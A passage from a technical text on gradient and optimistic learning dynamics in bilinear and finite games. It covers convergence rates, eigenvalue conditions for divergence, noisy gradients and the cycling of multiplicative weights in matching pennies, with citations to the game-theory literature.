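Setting n = 0 gives the outward spiral, and n = 1 gives the implicit step. At n = 1/2 the factor is exactly 1, so play stays on its circle, and convergence requires looking more than half a round ahead (n > 1/2).

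The table shows the long-run factor by which each update changes the distance to equilibrium in the scalar game.

| Rule | η = 0.1 | η = 0.25 | η = 0.5 | η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient | 1.005 | 1.031 | 1.118 | 1.166 |
| Alternating gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Implicit step | 0.995 | 0.970 | 0.894 | 0.857 |
| Extragradient | 0.995 | 0.970 | 0.901 | 0.877 |
| Optimistic | 0.995 | 0.966 | 0.707 | 1.057 |

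The three convergent rules are nearly identical for small step sizes. At η = 0.5 the optimistic method converges much faster than the update it approximates, but at η = 0.6 it diverges.

### The exact rate of the optimistic method

To see where those last numbers come from, look for solutions of the form xₜ = aλᵗ and yₜ = bλᵗ, where λ may be a complex number. Substituting them into the optimistic update for the scalar game gives

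aλ(λ − 1) = ηb(2λ − 1),  bλ(λ − 1) = −ηa(2λ − 1).

Multiplying the two equations and cancelling ab leaves the characteristic polynomial:

λ²(1 − λ)² + η²(1 − 2λ)² = 0.

Play converges from every start if all four roots have length below 1, and the longest root sets the pace. Writing s for (2λ − 1)² turns the equation into a quadratic,

s² − (2 − 16η²)s + 1 = 0,

whose two roots multiply to 1. For step sizes below 1/2 they are complex numbers of length 1. Then 2λ − 1 also has length 1, so every λ lies on the circle of radius 1/2 centred at 1/2. This circle touches the unit circle only at λ = 1, so all the roots are shorter than 1, and the longest satisfies

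|λ|² = (1 + √(1 − 4η²))/2.

When η is above 1/2, both values of s are negative real numbers, and one grows in magnitude as η increases. The magnitude of λ is then √(1 + |s|)/2, which reaches 1 when s = −3, at η = 1/√3 (about 0.577).

At η = 1/2 both values of s equal −1, so λ = (1 ± i)/2, with length 1/√2, or about 0.707. No other step size gives a faster rate in the scalar game. Because the roots coincide, the distance to equilibrium shrinks like t × 0.707ᵗ instead of 0.707ᵗ. If play starts at (1, 0) and the previous action is also set to (1, 0), the distance is 0.24 after ten rounds and about one millionth after 50.

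### Any matrix

Rotating each player's coordinates can make A diagonal, with its singular values on the diagonal. The game then splits into separate scalar games with payoffs σxy, each with effective step size ησ. Coordinates that have a singular value of zero, or are left unpaired because A is not square, don't affect either player's payoff and never change.

de Montbrun and Renault (2022), in *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games*, proved the resulting theorem for every non-zero matrix. Let μ_max and μ_min be the largest and smallest positive eigenvalues of AA', which are the squares of the singular values. If

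η < 1/√(3μ_max),

the optimistic method converges to an equilibrium from every start, and above this threshold some starts fail. The limit is the equilibrium closest to the starting point, with x₀ projected onto the kernel of A' and y₀ onto the kernel of A. For example, if the payoff is (x₁ − x₂)(y₁ − y₂), every x with equal entries is optimal for Row. A Row player who starts at (3, 1) ends at (2, 2), whatever Column does at the start. Play therefore doesn't drift within a large set of equilibria.

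For η below 1/(2√μ_max), the distance shrinks by a factor per round of

√((1 + √(1 − 4η²μ_min))/2),

and no smaller factor holds for all starts. Between 1/(2√μ_max) and the threshold, the largest singular value may set the pace instead, through the factor

√(2η²μ_max + η√μ_max √(4η²μ_max − 1)).

The best step size balances the two. If the singular values are 0, 1 and 2, the best η is about 0.28, and the distance to equilibrium in both scalar games is multiplied by 0.956 each round. The best factor in the scalar game was 0.707, so the unequal singular values slow convergence considerably. When the largest singular value is much greater than the smallest positive one, the best factor is about 1 − μ_min/(6μ_max). With singular values of 10 and 1, each tenfold reduction in the distance takes about 1,400 rounds.

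De Montbrun and Renault credit the optimistic method to Popov, and the GAN literature later rediscovered it. Gidel and colleagues derived it as a version of extragradient that reuses an earlier trial gradient. They trace the extragradient idea past Korpelevich to Polyak's 1963 proposal to stabilise markets with extrapolated prices. Daskalakis and colleagues were the first to prove that actual play under the optimistic method gets close to equilibrium in bilinear games. Their bound guarantees only that play reaches a neighbourhood of equilibrium whose size depends on the step size, so higher accuracy requires smaller steps. De Montbrun and Renault calculate that, under this bound, coming within ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds, up to a logarithmic factor.

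Liang and Stokes (2018), in *Interaction Matters*, replaced this with an exponential rate at a fixed step size, for square matrices of full rank. Their bound for the scalar game guarantees a factor of 0.939 per round at a step size where the true factor is 0.924. Mokhtari and colleagues then compared the extragradient and optimistic methods with the implicit step to derive exponential rates for both, again for square matrices of full rank. The number of rounds grows in proportion to μ_max/μ_min. Their proof uses a much smaller step size, 1/(40√μ_max), which makes the method slower than necessary.

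*Convergence of gradient methods on bilinear zero-sum games* (Zhang and Yu, 2020) gives exact convergence conditions for several variants when the matrix is invertible. For small steps, the optimistic update converges not only with weights of 2 and −1 but also with any weight on the latest gradient between one and three times the size of the weight on the previous one. If optimistic players also take turns, the threshold rises from 0.577 to 2/3 in the scalar game. Momentum, which adds a fraction of the last move to the next and speeds up ordinary minimisation, never converges with simultaneous updates. It converges with alternating updates if the fraction is negative, so that each move partly undoes the last.

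### Games without an equilibrium, and delayed payoffs

Linear terms don't prevent convergence as long as an equilibrium exists, since they only shift it. With payoff x'Ay + b'x + c'y, equilibrium requires Ay = −b and A'x = −c, and these equations may have no solution. For example, suppose the payoff is x₁y₁ + x₂ for Row and its negative for Column. Row always gains by raising x₂, whatever Column does, so there is no equilibrium. Under the optimistic method, x₁ and y₁ still converge to zero, but x₂ rises by η every round. De Montbrun and Renault proved that play always diverges when there is no equilibrium.

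The theorem also assumes that players see the payoffs of each round before the next one. An advertiser, for example, may learn only much later whether an advertisement led to a sale. If payoffs arrive m rounds late, a forecast for the next round has to cover the missing rounds as well. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that a method that does this by giving the latest known payoffs a weight of m + 1 still converges exponentially. But their guaranteed convergence time grows like m⁵, because the steps must shrink like 1/m². Looking about m/2 rounds further ahead allows larger steps and reduces the growth to m² log m. Looking further ahead helps less without delay, because the implicit step can already converge as fast as one likes with larger steps. With delay, the steps have to be small, and for small steps the formula above gives a pull towards equilibrium proportional to 2n − 1.

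### Noisy gradients

Suppose each payoff measurement has an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation s. When a learner minimises a curved objective, the pull towards the minimum is proportional to the step size η, while the noise adds a term proportional to η² to the squared distance, so smaller steps bring the learner closer to the minimum. In a bilinear game, rotation around the equilibrium removes this advantage of smaller steps.

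In the scalar game, the extragradient method reduces the squared distance by a fraction η² − η⁴ per update. The noise adds 2s²(η² + η⁴). These balance when the mean squared distance is

2s²(1 + η²)/(1 − η²),

which tends to 2s² as the steps shrink. With s = 0.1, players end up about 0.14 from equilibrium whether η is 0.1 or 0.01; the smaller step only takes longer to get there. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Extragradient for Bilinear Games* (2021) proves the same in a more general setting: the last iterate contracts to a neighbourhood whose size doesn't depend on the step size, so the standard remedy of shrinking steps is not enough. The optimistic method faces the same balance at small step sizes, since its pull is also of order η². Alternating gradient steps have no pull at all. The noise raises their conserved quantity by 2η²s² per round on average, so play drifts outwards without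 limit.

Three repairs work, at different prices.

| Repair | How it works | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Two step sizes | a long trial step, then a short real step | a trial in every round |
| Averaging with restarts | average the play so far, then start again from the average | the guarantee is for averages |
| Hamiltonian gradient | descend on the size of both players' gradients | players need more than their own payoffs |

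*Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively* (2020) studies the extragradient method with separate step sizes, γ for the trial step and η for the real step. The pull is then about 2γη − η², while the noise still adds about 2η²s², so shrinking η alone now helps. With s = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and η = 0.01, the typical distance from equilibrium falls from 0.14 to 0.016. In the paper's bilinear experiments, the method converged only when the two step sizes shrank at different rates.

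The 2021 paper on stochastic extragradient uses averaging with restarts as its remedy. This suits someone computing an equilibrium better than players who care how they do in each round.

The Hamiltonian method minimises (|Ay|² + |A'x|²)/2, which is zero exactly at the equilibria. In the scalar game this is (x² + y²)/2, so the players move straight to the centre instead of circling it, and the pull is proportional to η again. *Stochastic Hamiltonian Gradient Methods for Smooth Games* (Vincent, Bérard and colleagues, 2020) used this method to give the first guarantees with explicit rates for actual play in noisy unconstrained bilinear games. Constant steps reach a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, while decreasing steps or variance-reduced estimates reach the equilibrium itself. But Row's update is −ηAA'x, which depends on how Row's own action changes Column's payoffs, and Row can't work this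 out from the payoffs of a single round.

A simpler remedy is to reduce s by averaging more samples in each round. In simulations by Daskalakis and colleagues, the optimistic method stayed stable with noisy gradients as long as each gradient came from a reasonably large batch of samples.

### A little friction

All these difficulties come from payoffs that are exactly linear. Suppose Row pays a small cost αx²/2 for large actions, which goes to Column so that the game remains zero-sum. Row's gradient becomes y − αx, and Column's stays −x. As long as α is below 2, one simultaneous update then multiplies the squared distance in the long run by

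1 − αη + η²

per round, so plain gradient steps converge if η < α. With α = 0.1, a step size of 0.05 converges, 0.1 keeps play on a closed orbit and 0.2 spirals outwards. Under alternating steps of moderate size the η² term disappears, and any positive friction is enough. Column settles too, although Column's own payoff is still linear in y, because rotation keeps turning Column's distance from equilibrium into Row's, where the friction reduces it.

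*Local Convergence of Gradient Methods for Min-Max Games* (Wang and Chizat, 2023) shows that, even in larger games, a quadratic penalty on a single coordinate of one player makes gradient play converge for almost every matrix, given small enough steps. The exceptions, which have probability zero for a random matrix, are matrices with a rotation that does not involve that coordinate. For example, if the payoff is x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ and only x₁ is penalized, x₂ and y₂ keep circling.

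The speed of convergence is proportional to α when α is small. In ordinary minimisation, the flattest direction determines the speed. Wang and Chizat found that when rotation dominates and the costs are spread over many coordinates, the typical speed depends on the average of the costs instead, because rotation carries each direction through those with costs.

Friction also moves the equilibrium. If the payoff before the cost is xy + bx + cy, the equilibrium is at x = −c and y = −b. With the cost, Column's equilibrium action moves to −b − αc, because Row's marginal gain from changing x must now equal the slope of the cost at x = −c. A larger α speeds up convergence but moves the limit further from the original equilibrium.

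## Bilinear games that are not zero-sum

When Row's payoff is x'Ay and Column's is x'By, Row's payoff vector is Ay and Column's is B'x. If actions are unbounded, both vectors must be zero at an equilibrium, so the equilibria are the pairs (x, y) with B'x = 0 and Ay = 0. This set is Ker(B') × Ker(A), where Ker(M) is the set of vectors that the matrix M sends to zero. Each player's equilibrium condition therefore depends only on the other's payoffs, because each player's action must leave the other indifferent among all actions. Under gradient rules, however, players respond to their own payoffs. Whether this leads them to an equilibrium depends on how A and B are related.

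### One number each

Suppose each player chooses one number and the payoffs are axy and bxy. If neither a nor b is zero, the only equilibrium is (0, 0), whatever their signs. The signs do affect learning. Substituting solutions of the form λᵗ into the optimistic method, as in the zero-sum game, gives

λ²(1 − λ)² = ab η²(1 − 2λ)².

If ab is negative, this is the zero-sum equation with η√|ab| in place of η, so play converges exponentially from every start if η < 1/√(3|ab|). If ab is positive, one solution is

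λ = (1 + 2k + √(1 + 4k²))/2, where k = η√(ab),

which is above 1 at every step size. Play then diverges from almost every start.

| Payoffs to Row and Column | ab | Optimistic method, starting at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| xy, −xy | −1 | converges to (0, 0) if η < 0.577 |
| xy, −4xy | −4 | converges to (0, 0) if η < 0.289 |
| xy, 0 | 0 | y stays at 1 and x rises by η every round |
| xy, xy | 1 | both actions grow exponentially |

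When both players earn xy and start at (1, 0) with a step size of 0.1, x + y grows by about 11% per round while x − y shrinks by about 9%. After 50 rounds, both actions are about 91 and each player earns over 8,000 per round. Play converges to the equilibrium only if it starts with x + y = 0.

Quadrupling Column's payoffs has the same effect as quadrupling Column's step size, so if the players use different step sizes, only the product of the two matters. Hadiji and Sachs (2026), in *Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes*, found the same dependence for an optimistic form of multiplicative weights in finite two-player games, and derived a nearly exact threshold for the product that separates stable from unstable equilibria. One player can therefore take large steps if the other takes small ones.

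### The eigenvalue condition

When actions are vectors, the matrix B'A plays the role of ab. If Column's action changes by v, Row's payoff vector changes by Av. Row moves in that direction, which changes Column's payoff vector by a multiple of B'Av. B'A therefore describes one round of feedback from Column through Row and back to Column.

To make this exact, substitute xₜ = λᵗu and yₜ = λᵗv into the optimistic update:

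λ(λ − 1)u = η(2λ − 1)Av,  λ(λ − 1)v = η(2λ − 1)B'u.

Eliminating u shows that v is an eigenvector of B'A whose eigenvalue μ satisfies the scalar equation above with μ in place of ab. Each eigenvalue μ therefore behaves like a scalar game with ab = μ, and it gives convergence if it is real and negative.

Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2022 that if A and B are square and invertible and every eigenvalue of A'B is real and negative, the optimistic method converges exponentially to equilibrium. (A'B is the transpose of B'A, so the two have the same eigenvalues.) The step size can be anything up to 1/(2√γ), where γ is the largest magnitude of an eigenvalue. In a zero-sum game, A'B is −A'A, which meets the condition whenever A is invertible. In a 2022 preprint, de Montbrun and Renault proved a similar theorem that also covers singular and non-square matrices, under an extra assumption explained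 below. The rate is the zero-sum rate, with the magnitudes of these eigenvalues in place of the squared singular values.

The condition can hold even when some pairs of players are not opponents. Anagnostides and colleagues extended it to games in which one player plays a separate bilinear game with each of several others, where the test applies to the sum of the feedback matrices. For example, suppose the first player chooses x and earns x(y + z), the second chooses y and earns xy, and the third chooses z and earns −2xz. The first two have a common interest, but the feedback terms, 1 and −2, sum to −1, so play converges.

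De Montbrun and Renault also used the condition to speed up the solution of zero-sum games. Someone who only wants Column's equilibrium strategy can give the simulated Column player any payoffs that lead to the same answer. If A is invertible, choosing B so that B'A is minus the identity matrix makes all the eigenvalues −1. Step sizes close to 1/2 then bring the factor per round close to 0.707, the best factor in the scalar game, however unequal the singular values of A are. For other matrices, they use a generalised inverse. However, anyone who has the inverse of A can solve the equilibrium equations directly, so the speed-up matters less. The journal version, *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in General-Sum Bilinear Games* (De Montbrun and Renault, 2025), also outlines an extension to "hidden" bilinear games, where players control x and y only indirectly, through other parameters.

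### When smaller steps make things worse

The eigenvalue condition is nearly necessary. De Montbrun and Renault showed that if B'A has an eigenvalue that is neither zero nor a negative real number, then play diverges from some starts at every sufficiently small step size. To see why, write the square root of μ as r + is, choosing the root with r above zero. For small steps, the distance to equilibrium then changes per round by a factor of about

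1 + ηr − η²s²/2.

The outward push is proportional to η and the pull of the optimistic correction to η², so the push wins when η is small.

At larger step sizes, the pull toward equilibrium can be strong enough for play to converge. Suppose Row earns x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ and Column earns the negative of this plus 0.04(x₁y₂ − x₂y₁). The eigenvalues are −1 ± 0.04i, so r is about 0.02 and s about 1. With a step size of 0.02, the distance to equilibrium grows by about 0.02% per round. With a step size of 0.3, it shrinks by more than 4% per round. Play diverges for step sizes below about 0.04, so the usual response to instability, taking smaller steps, would not fix it.

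If an eigenvalue is positive, no step size helps. Anagnostides and colleagues extended this to a much wider class of rules, in which each player's next action is a fixed weighted sum of their own past actions and past payoff vectors. The class includes plain gradient steps, the optimistic method and momentum. For each such rule, they constructed a game in which it diverges by choosing payoffs that give A'B a suitable positive eigenvalue. They exclude only rules that ignore payoffs or whose resting points aren't equilibria.

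### Singular matrices

If A or B is singular, play can diverge even when no eigenvalue is outside the allowed range. In de Montbrun and Renault's example, the payoffs are

(x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂) for Row and (x₁ − x₂)(y₁ + y₂) for Column.

At equilibrium, x₁ = x₂ and y₁ + y₂ = 0. But x₁ and x₂ always contribute equally to Row's payoff, so Row changes both by the same amount and x₁ − x₂ never changes. Play therefore can't reach equilibrium unless x₁ and x₂ start equal. If x₁ − x₂ starts at 1, Column raises y₁ and y₂ by η each in every round, which leads Row to raise x₁ and x₂ by larger and larger amounts.

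All the eigenvalues of B'A are zero here, and no λ has absolute value above 1, but some solutions grow like t or t² instead of following λᵗ. De Montbrun and Renault therefore assume that the matrix that carries the last two rounds of play to the next round is diagonalizable, so that the solution from any starting point is a combination of λᵗ solutions. The scalar game with payoffs xy and 0 also violates this assumption. The assumption is unnecessary when the payoff matrices are invertible, because then every λ has absolute value strictly below 1, and exponential decay outweighs any power of t.

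Some singular games do pass the test. Suppose the payoffs are (x₁ + 2x₂)y₁ for Row and −x₁(2y₁ + y₂) for Column. The equilibria are then all pairs with x₁ = 0 and y₁ = 0. With a step size of 0.1, the distance to equilibrium shrinks by about 1% per round. In a zero-sum game, players end up at the equilibrium closest to where they started, but here Row can only move along (1, 2). Starting from (1, 0), Row therefore ends at (0, −2), although (0, 0) is closer.

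### Common interests, with and without bounds

If both players earn xy, the game is a common-interest game with potential xy, but the players never settle. The ascent inequality still holds. The gradient of xy changes by exactly the distance moved, so L = 1, and plain gradient steps with η up to 1 raise the potential by at least |Δ|²/(2η). From (1, 1) with a step size of 0.1, play moves to (1.1, 1.1) and the potential rises by 0.21, more than twice the guaranteed 0.1.

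The argument fails at the next step, which adds up these increases in the potential and concludes that the players' movements must shrink to zero. That conclusion requires the potential to have an upper bound, and xy has none. In a finite game the potential always has one, because there are finitely many payoffs and mixed strategies only average them.

A bilinear game has an exact or weighted potential only if B is a positive multiple of A, apart from terms that are linear in x or y alone. In that case, B'A is a positive multiple of A'A, which has a positive eigenvalue unless A is zero. So gradient and optimistic play diverge from almost every start in every non-trivial bilinear potential game with unbounded actions.

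When both players are restricted to the interval from −1 to 1, projected gradient ascent converges to (1, 1) if x + y starts above zero, to (−1, −1) if it starts below zero, and to (0, 0) if it starts at exactly zero. The limits on actions create the two new equilibria, because at (1, 1), for example, both players would like to go further but can't. This game is the earlier matching game in another form. If x is the probability of A minus the probability of B, and likewise for y, the players' expected payoff in the matching game is (1 + xy)/2.

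Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, classified all games with two players and two actions in this way. Write u for the sum of Row's payoffs when both players choose the same action minus the sum when they choose different ones, and u' for the same quantity for Column. These correspond to a and b in the scalar game. The classification is for infinitesimally small gradient steps:

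- If uu' is positive, play ends at a corner, apart from exceptional starts.
- If uu' is zero, play ends on the boundary.
- If uu' is negative, play without the limits would follow ellipses around a centre. If the centre is inside the square of valid strategies, play ends up circling it forever, and if it is outside, play settles on the boundary.

While play circles, the players' average payoffs still approach those of a Nash equilibrium. Bounds therefore keep the players' strategies from growing without limit, but they don't stop the circling.

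### Strict equilibria that repel

The equilibrium of the unbounded game xy is weak, because a player whose opponent chooses 0 earns 0 whatever they do. A natural repair is to charge each player a cost for large actions, αx²/2 for Row and αy²/2 for Column. A player who leaves (0, 0) alone then loses, so the equilibrium is strict. With small gradient steps, however, play near it converges only if

α² > ab.

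In a zero-sum game ab is negative, and any positive cost is enough for learning to converge. If both players earn xy before costs, α must be above 1. With α = 0.5, the sum x + y grows by a factor of 1 + 0.5η per round, so the players move away from a strict equilibrium together. This can't happen in a finite game with small gradient steps, because strict equilibria lie at corners of the strategy space and players who start nearby move into them.

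*Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues, 2020) gives the general test for two players who each choose one number. It splits the players' influence on each other into a shared part p, equal for both players, and a rotational part z, equal and opposite. Let m be the average curvature of the players' payoffs in their own actions, and h half the difference between the two curvatures. A resting point is stable exactly when m is negative and m² + z² exceeds h² + p², so the rotational part helps stability and the shared part hurts it.

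Rotation can even stabilise points that aren't equilibria. Suppose Row's payoff is x²/4 + xy and Column's is −y²/2 − xy. The point (0, 0) is not an equilibrium, because Row would gain by moving in either direction. Here m = −0.25, h = 0.75, z has length 1 and p = 0. Since m is negative and m² + z² (about 1.06) is greater than h² + p² (about 0.56), gradient play that starts nearby still converges to (0, 0).

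Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, prove a version for any number of players and general smooth costs. Even in potential games, players who start at random almost surely don't converge to an equilibrium that attracts gradient play along some directions and repels it along others. The same holds if they see only noisy but unbiased gradients. The Nash condition considers only one player moving at a time, so a small joint move can still give players a reason to move further.

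### Whether infinite payoffs count as success

De Montbrun and Renault proved that, in a large class of bilinear games, play under the optimistic method either converges exponentially fast to a Nash equilibrium or makes both players' payoffs grow exponentially fast to infinity. The class includes every game in which B is a non-zero multiple of A, provided that an equilibrium exists and the steps are small enough. They regard infinite payoffs as a very desirable outcome that might count as a generalised equilibrium, and as a sign that cooperation emerges unintentionally.

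The players earn more than they would at (0, 0), but the second outcome is mostly another description of divergence. For very small steps, Row's action changes at the rate Ay, so the squared length of x changes at the rate 2x'Ay, which is twice Row's payoff. The same holds for Column. Players whose actions grow steadily must therefore have positive and growing payoffs, whether or not they are cooperating in any sense. Each player could still gain without limit by deviating alone.

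Infinite payoffs also hide differences that matter once actions have limits. In the coordination game that pays 2 for matching on A and 1 for matching on B, each player's expected payoff is 1 − p − q + 3pq, where p and q are the probabilities that the two players choose A. If p and q could be any numbers, the payoff would go to infinity whether both rose or both fell. Since they are probabilities, the payoff stops at 2 if both rise and at 1 if both fall. Every application has limits on actions, money or computer arithmetic, so the unbounded model can show which way the players move but not how good their final payoff is.

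### Convergence to a poor equilibrium

The opposite problem also occurs: the optimistic method converges when the players would be better off if it didn't. Anagnostides and colleagues give this example:

Row earns x₁(y₁ − 2y₂) + x₂(y₂ − y₁),

Column earns x₁(y₁ + y₂) + x₂(y₁ − y₂).

The eigenvalues of A'B are −1 and −2, so with small enough steps play converges to the only equilibrium, (0, 0), where both earn nothing. Now limit each player's two numbers to a total absolute value of at most R. If both players choose (R, 0), each earns R², and neither can gain by deviating. With R = 10, that is 100 each instead of nothing. But players who start far enough inside the limits never touch them, so they follow the same path as in the unbounded game and end up with zero. (Players who start at the better equilibrium stay there.)

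This also limits the optimistic reading of infinite payoffs. Without limits on their strategies, the players could earn as much as they liked by both choosing (t, 0) with a large enough t, yet learning leads them to zero. Anagnostides and colleagues conclude that stability may conflict with efficiency outside zero-sum games. The method is attractive for training GANs because it damps every rotation, but it does so regardless of what the players earn at the centre.

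### Games close to zero-sum

The condition on eigenvalues can fail in games that are almost zero-sum. For any positive ε, Anagnostides and colleagues consider the payoffs

x₁y₁ + (ε/2)x₂y₂ and −x₁y₁ + (ε/2)x₂y₂.

The payoffs sum to εx₂y₂, so a small enough ε makes the game as close to zero-sum as we like. But the players have a common interest in the second coordinate, which gives A'B a positive eigenvalue of ε²/4. As a result, x₂ and y₂ diverge, while x₁ and y₁ converge. If Column's payoff were exactly the negative of Row's, all the coordinates would converge.

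With ε = 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, x₂ + y₂ doubles about every 1,400 rounds. In the zero-sum version, the distance of x₂ and y₂ from equilibrium halves only about every 5.5 million rounds. A tiny departure from zero-sum causes divergence here because the zero-sum game barely converges in that direction. The example also chooses A to suit ε. If A is invertible and the step size is fixed at a value where the zero-sum game converges, every λ has absolute value below 1 and changes continuously with B, so play still converges when the departure is small enough. How small it must be depends on the smallest singular value of A and on the step size. In the earlier game with eigenvalues −1 ± 0.04i, both singular values of A are 1, and the departure causes divergence only for step sizes below about 0.04.

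### The doubled method

De Montbrun and Renault found a variant that converges to an equilibrium in every bilinear game that has one, if the steps are small enough. It uses the fact that the two equilibrium conditions are separate. Row needs B'x = 0, which is also the condition for x to be optimal in a zero-sum game where Row tries to minimise Column's payoff x'By. Column needs Ay = 0, the condition for y to be optimal in a zero-sum game where Column tries to minimise x'Ay. The method therefore solves both zero-sum games side by side. Row's half pairs the real action x with an imaginary opponent's action ŷ:

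xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 2ηBŷₜ + ηBŷₜ₋₁,  ŷₜ₊₁ = ŷₜ + 2ηB'xₜ − ηB'xₜ₋₁.

Column's half does the same with A. Each half is the optimistic method applied to a zero-sum game, so it converges exponentially. The real actions x and y therefore approach the equilibrium closest to where they started.

Row's half contains B but not A, so Row needs to know how Column's payoffs depend on both players' actions and doesn't use Row's own payoffs. Likewise, Column needs to know Row's payoffs. The method is therefore the opposite of an uncoupled rule. The halves also don't interact, so each player could compute their equilibrium action without watching the other play.

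This method works well for computing an equilibrium, but it is a strange description of learning because each player tries to lower the other's payoff. When both players earn xy, Row adjusts x to lower the payoff they share, and both finish at (0, 0) with a payoff of zero. The method converges there because the players do not follow their own incentives, which would drive them away from that point.

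The trick also depends on unbounded actions. In a finite game, a pair of strategies that are optimal in the two zero-sum games need not be a Nash equilibrium. De Montbrun and Renault calculated that the two notions coincide with probability 2/9 in two-player games with two actions each, when all eight payoffs are drawn independently and uniformly from the same interval.

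## Finite zero-sum games

In a finite potential game, small gradient steps bring actual play towards equilibrium, while average play under no-regret rules may settle at a coarse correlated equilibrium that isn't a Nash equilibrium. In a finite zero-sum game, Row's payoff is x'Ay and Column's is −x'Ay, as in the unbounded game xy, except that x and y are now lists of probabilities. If both players use no-regret rules, their average strategies converge to equilibrium, but under most of the standard rules their actual play never does.

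### Why the averages converge

The usual measure of closeness to equilibrium in these games is the duality gap, the most Row could gain by deviating plus the most Column could gain. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, and a profile with a gap of ε or less is an ε-Nash equilibrium.

Let x̄ and ȳ be the players' average strategies over T rounds. Row's best fixed action would have earned maxₐ (Aȳ)(a) per round, and Column's best fixed action would have held Row to min_b (x̄'A)(b). Regret subtracts what each player really earned. In a zero-sum game those earnings add up to zero in every round, so they cancel when we add the two regrets:

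[Reg_Row(T) + Reg_Column(T)] / T = maxₐ (Aȳ)(a) − min_b (x̄'A)(b).

The right side is the duality gap of (x̄, ȳ). If both players use no-regret rules, the left side shrinks to zero and the averages approach equilibrium. If their regret is of order √T, the averages form an ε-Nash equilibrium after order 1/ε² rounds. The duality gap can't be negative, so the sum of the two regrets must be at least zero.

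Whether the averages converge depends only on the sum of the players' regrets, so the learning rules needn't be no-regret against every opponent. Fictitious play doesn't have that property, but Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that its averages converge in every finite zero-sum game. In *Optimism Without Regularization*, Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025) studied a version that counts the latest payoffs twice. When each player has two actions and the game has a unique equilibrium in which both players mix, the sum of its regrets never exceeds a constant, so the gap of the averages falls like 1/T. Having the players take turns helps less, since in matching pennies the regret of alternating fictitious play grows at least like √T from nearly every start. Both results concern the averages. Actual play consists of pure strategies, so it can't approach a mixed equilibrium.

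### Matching pennies in continuous time

Suppose Row wins 1 from Column if their coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Row plays heads with probability p and Column with probability q, and the only equilibrium is at p = q = 1/2. Under the replicator dynamics, the continuous-time form of multiplicative weights, p changes at the rate 2p(1 − p)(2q − 1) and q at the rate −2q(1 − q)(2p − 1). The product

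p(1 − p) q(1 − q)

then never changes. From (0.8, 0.5) it stays at 0.04, and play follows a closed loop through (0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) back to the start. Row's log-odds of heads, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise at the rate 2(2q − 1). They return to their old value after each lap, so Column's average probability of heads over the lap is exactly 1/2. The same goes for Row. The averages are at equilibrium after every lap, and actual play never gets any closer.

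*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves a general version for continuous-time FTRL. If a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, then from almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often. The payoffs of a player's actions don't depend on that player's own strategy, so the process preserves volume in the space of score differences between actions. A conserved quantity, which for multiplicative weights in matching pennies amounts to the product above, keeps those differences bounded. Together, these two properties allow the same recurrence argument as for alternating gradient steps in the unbounded game.

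The players may use different regularizers, and each player's regret never exceeds a constant. So learners can do as well as possible on regret and still cycle.

If some actions appear in no equilibrium, their probabilities shrink to zero. For example, if Row has a third action in matching pennies that loses 2 to Column whatever Column does, Row eventually all but stops using it, and play ends up circling among the original actions. Mertikopoulos and colleagues conclude that, trivial cases aside, continuous-time FTRL converges only if the game has a unique equilibrium and that equilibrium is pure.

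### Drift to the boundary in rounds

When play happens in rounds instead of continuous time, it moves outside its loop. If we plot the players' log-odds against each other, the loops are convex curves. Each round of multiplicative weights takes a straight step along the tangent, so it lands outside the curve. Plain gradient steps spiral outwards in the unbounded game for the same reason. The table shows one lap from (0.8, 0.5), with a step size of 0.5 for the version in rounds.

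| | Row's start | Column's lowest q | Row's lowest p | Column's highest q | Row's highest p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous time | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Rounds | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The lap in rounds ends in round 20, when Row plays heads 99% of the time.

*Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) showed that this drift is general. It tracks the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of play from equilibrium, which is the sum over both players' actions of x*(a) ln(x*(a)/x(a)), where x* is the equilibrium strategy and x the current one. In games with a fully mixed equilibrium, this divergence never falls, and play moves towards the boundary, where some probabilities are zero. This holds even if the players use different or decreasing step sizes.

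Cheung (2018) independently found the same result in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*. With equal step sizes, the divergence rises in each round by an amount proportional to the variance of a player's payoffs across the actions they might draw. That variance is positive everywhere except at equilibria and on the boundary. The divergence can't stay bounded, because play would then remain in a region where the variance is at least some positive constant, and the divergence would eventually exceed the bound.

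Cheung proved that if the equilibrium is unique and fully mixed, and steps are small, at least two of the probabilities keep falling below every positive threshold and recovering above a fixed level, so play goes to the boundary without settling at a corner.

All of this assumes that players see the payoffs against each other's probabilities. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that play still goes to the boundary when they see only payoffs against the actions drawn. If the game has a fully mixed equilibrium with rational probabilities, the expected time for play to return to a region away from the boundary after leaving it is infinite. The same kind of randomness helped in coordination games because players could settle on a strict equilibrium, but matching pennies has no strict equilibrium.

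Even when the players' strategies drift away from equilibrium, their time averages can still converge to it. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that gradient descent with a fixed step size still has vanishing regret per round in zero-sum games where each player has two actions.

### How optimism restores convergence

An optimistic rule counts the latest payoffs twice, using them as a forecast of the next round's payoffs. In matching pennies, with the same start and step size as in the table, the turning points of optimistic multiplicative weights are 0.80, 0.20, 0.28, 0.66 and 0.61, so play spirals inwards.

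The reason lies in a sharper regret bound that Vasilis Syrgkanis and colleagues proved in 2015:

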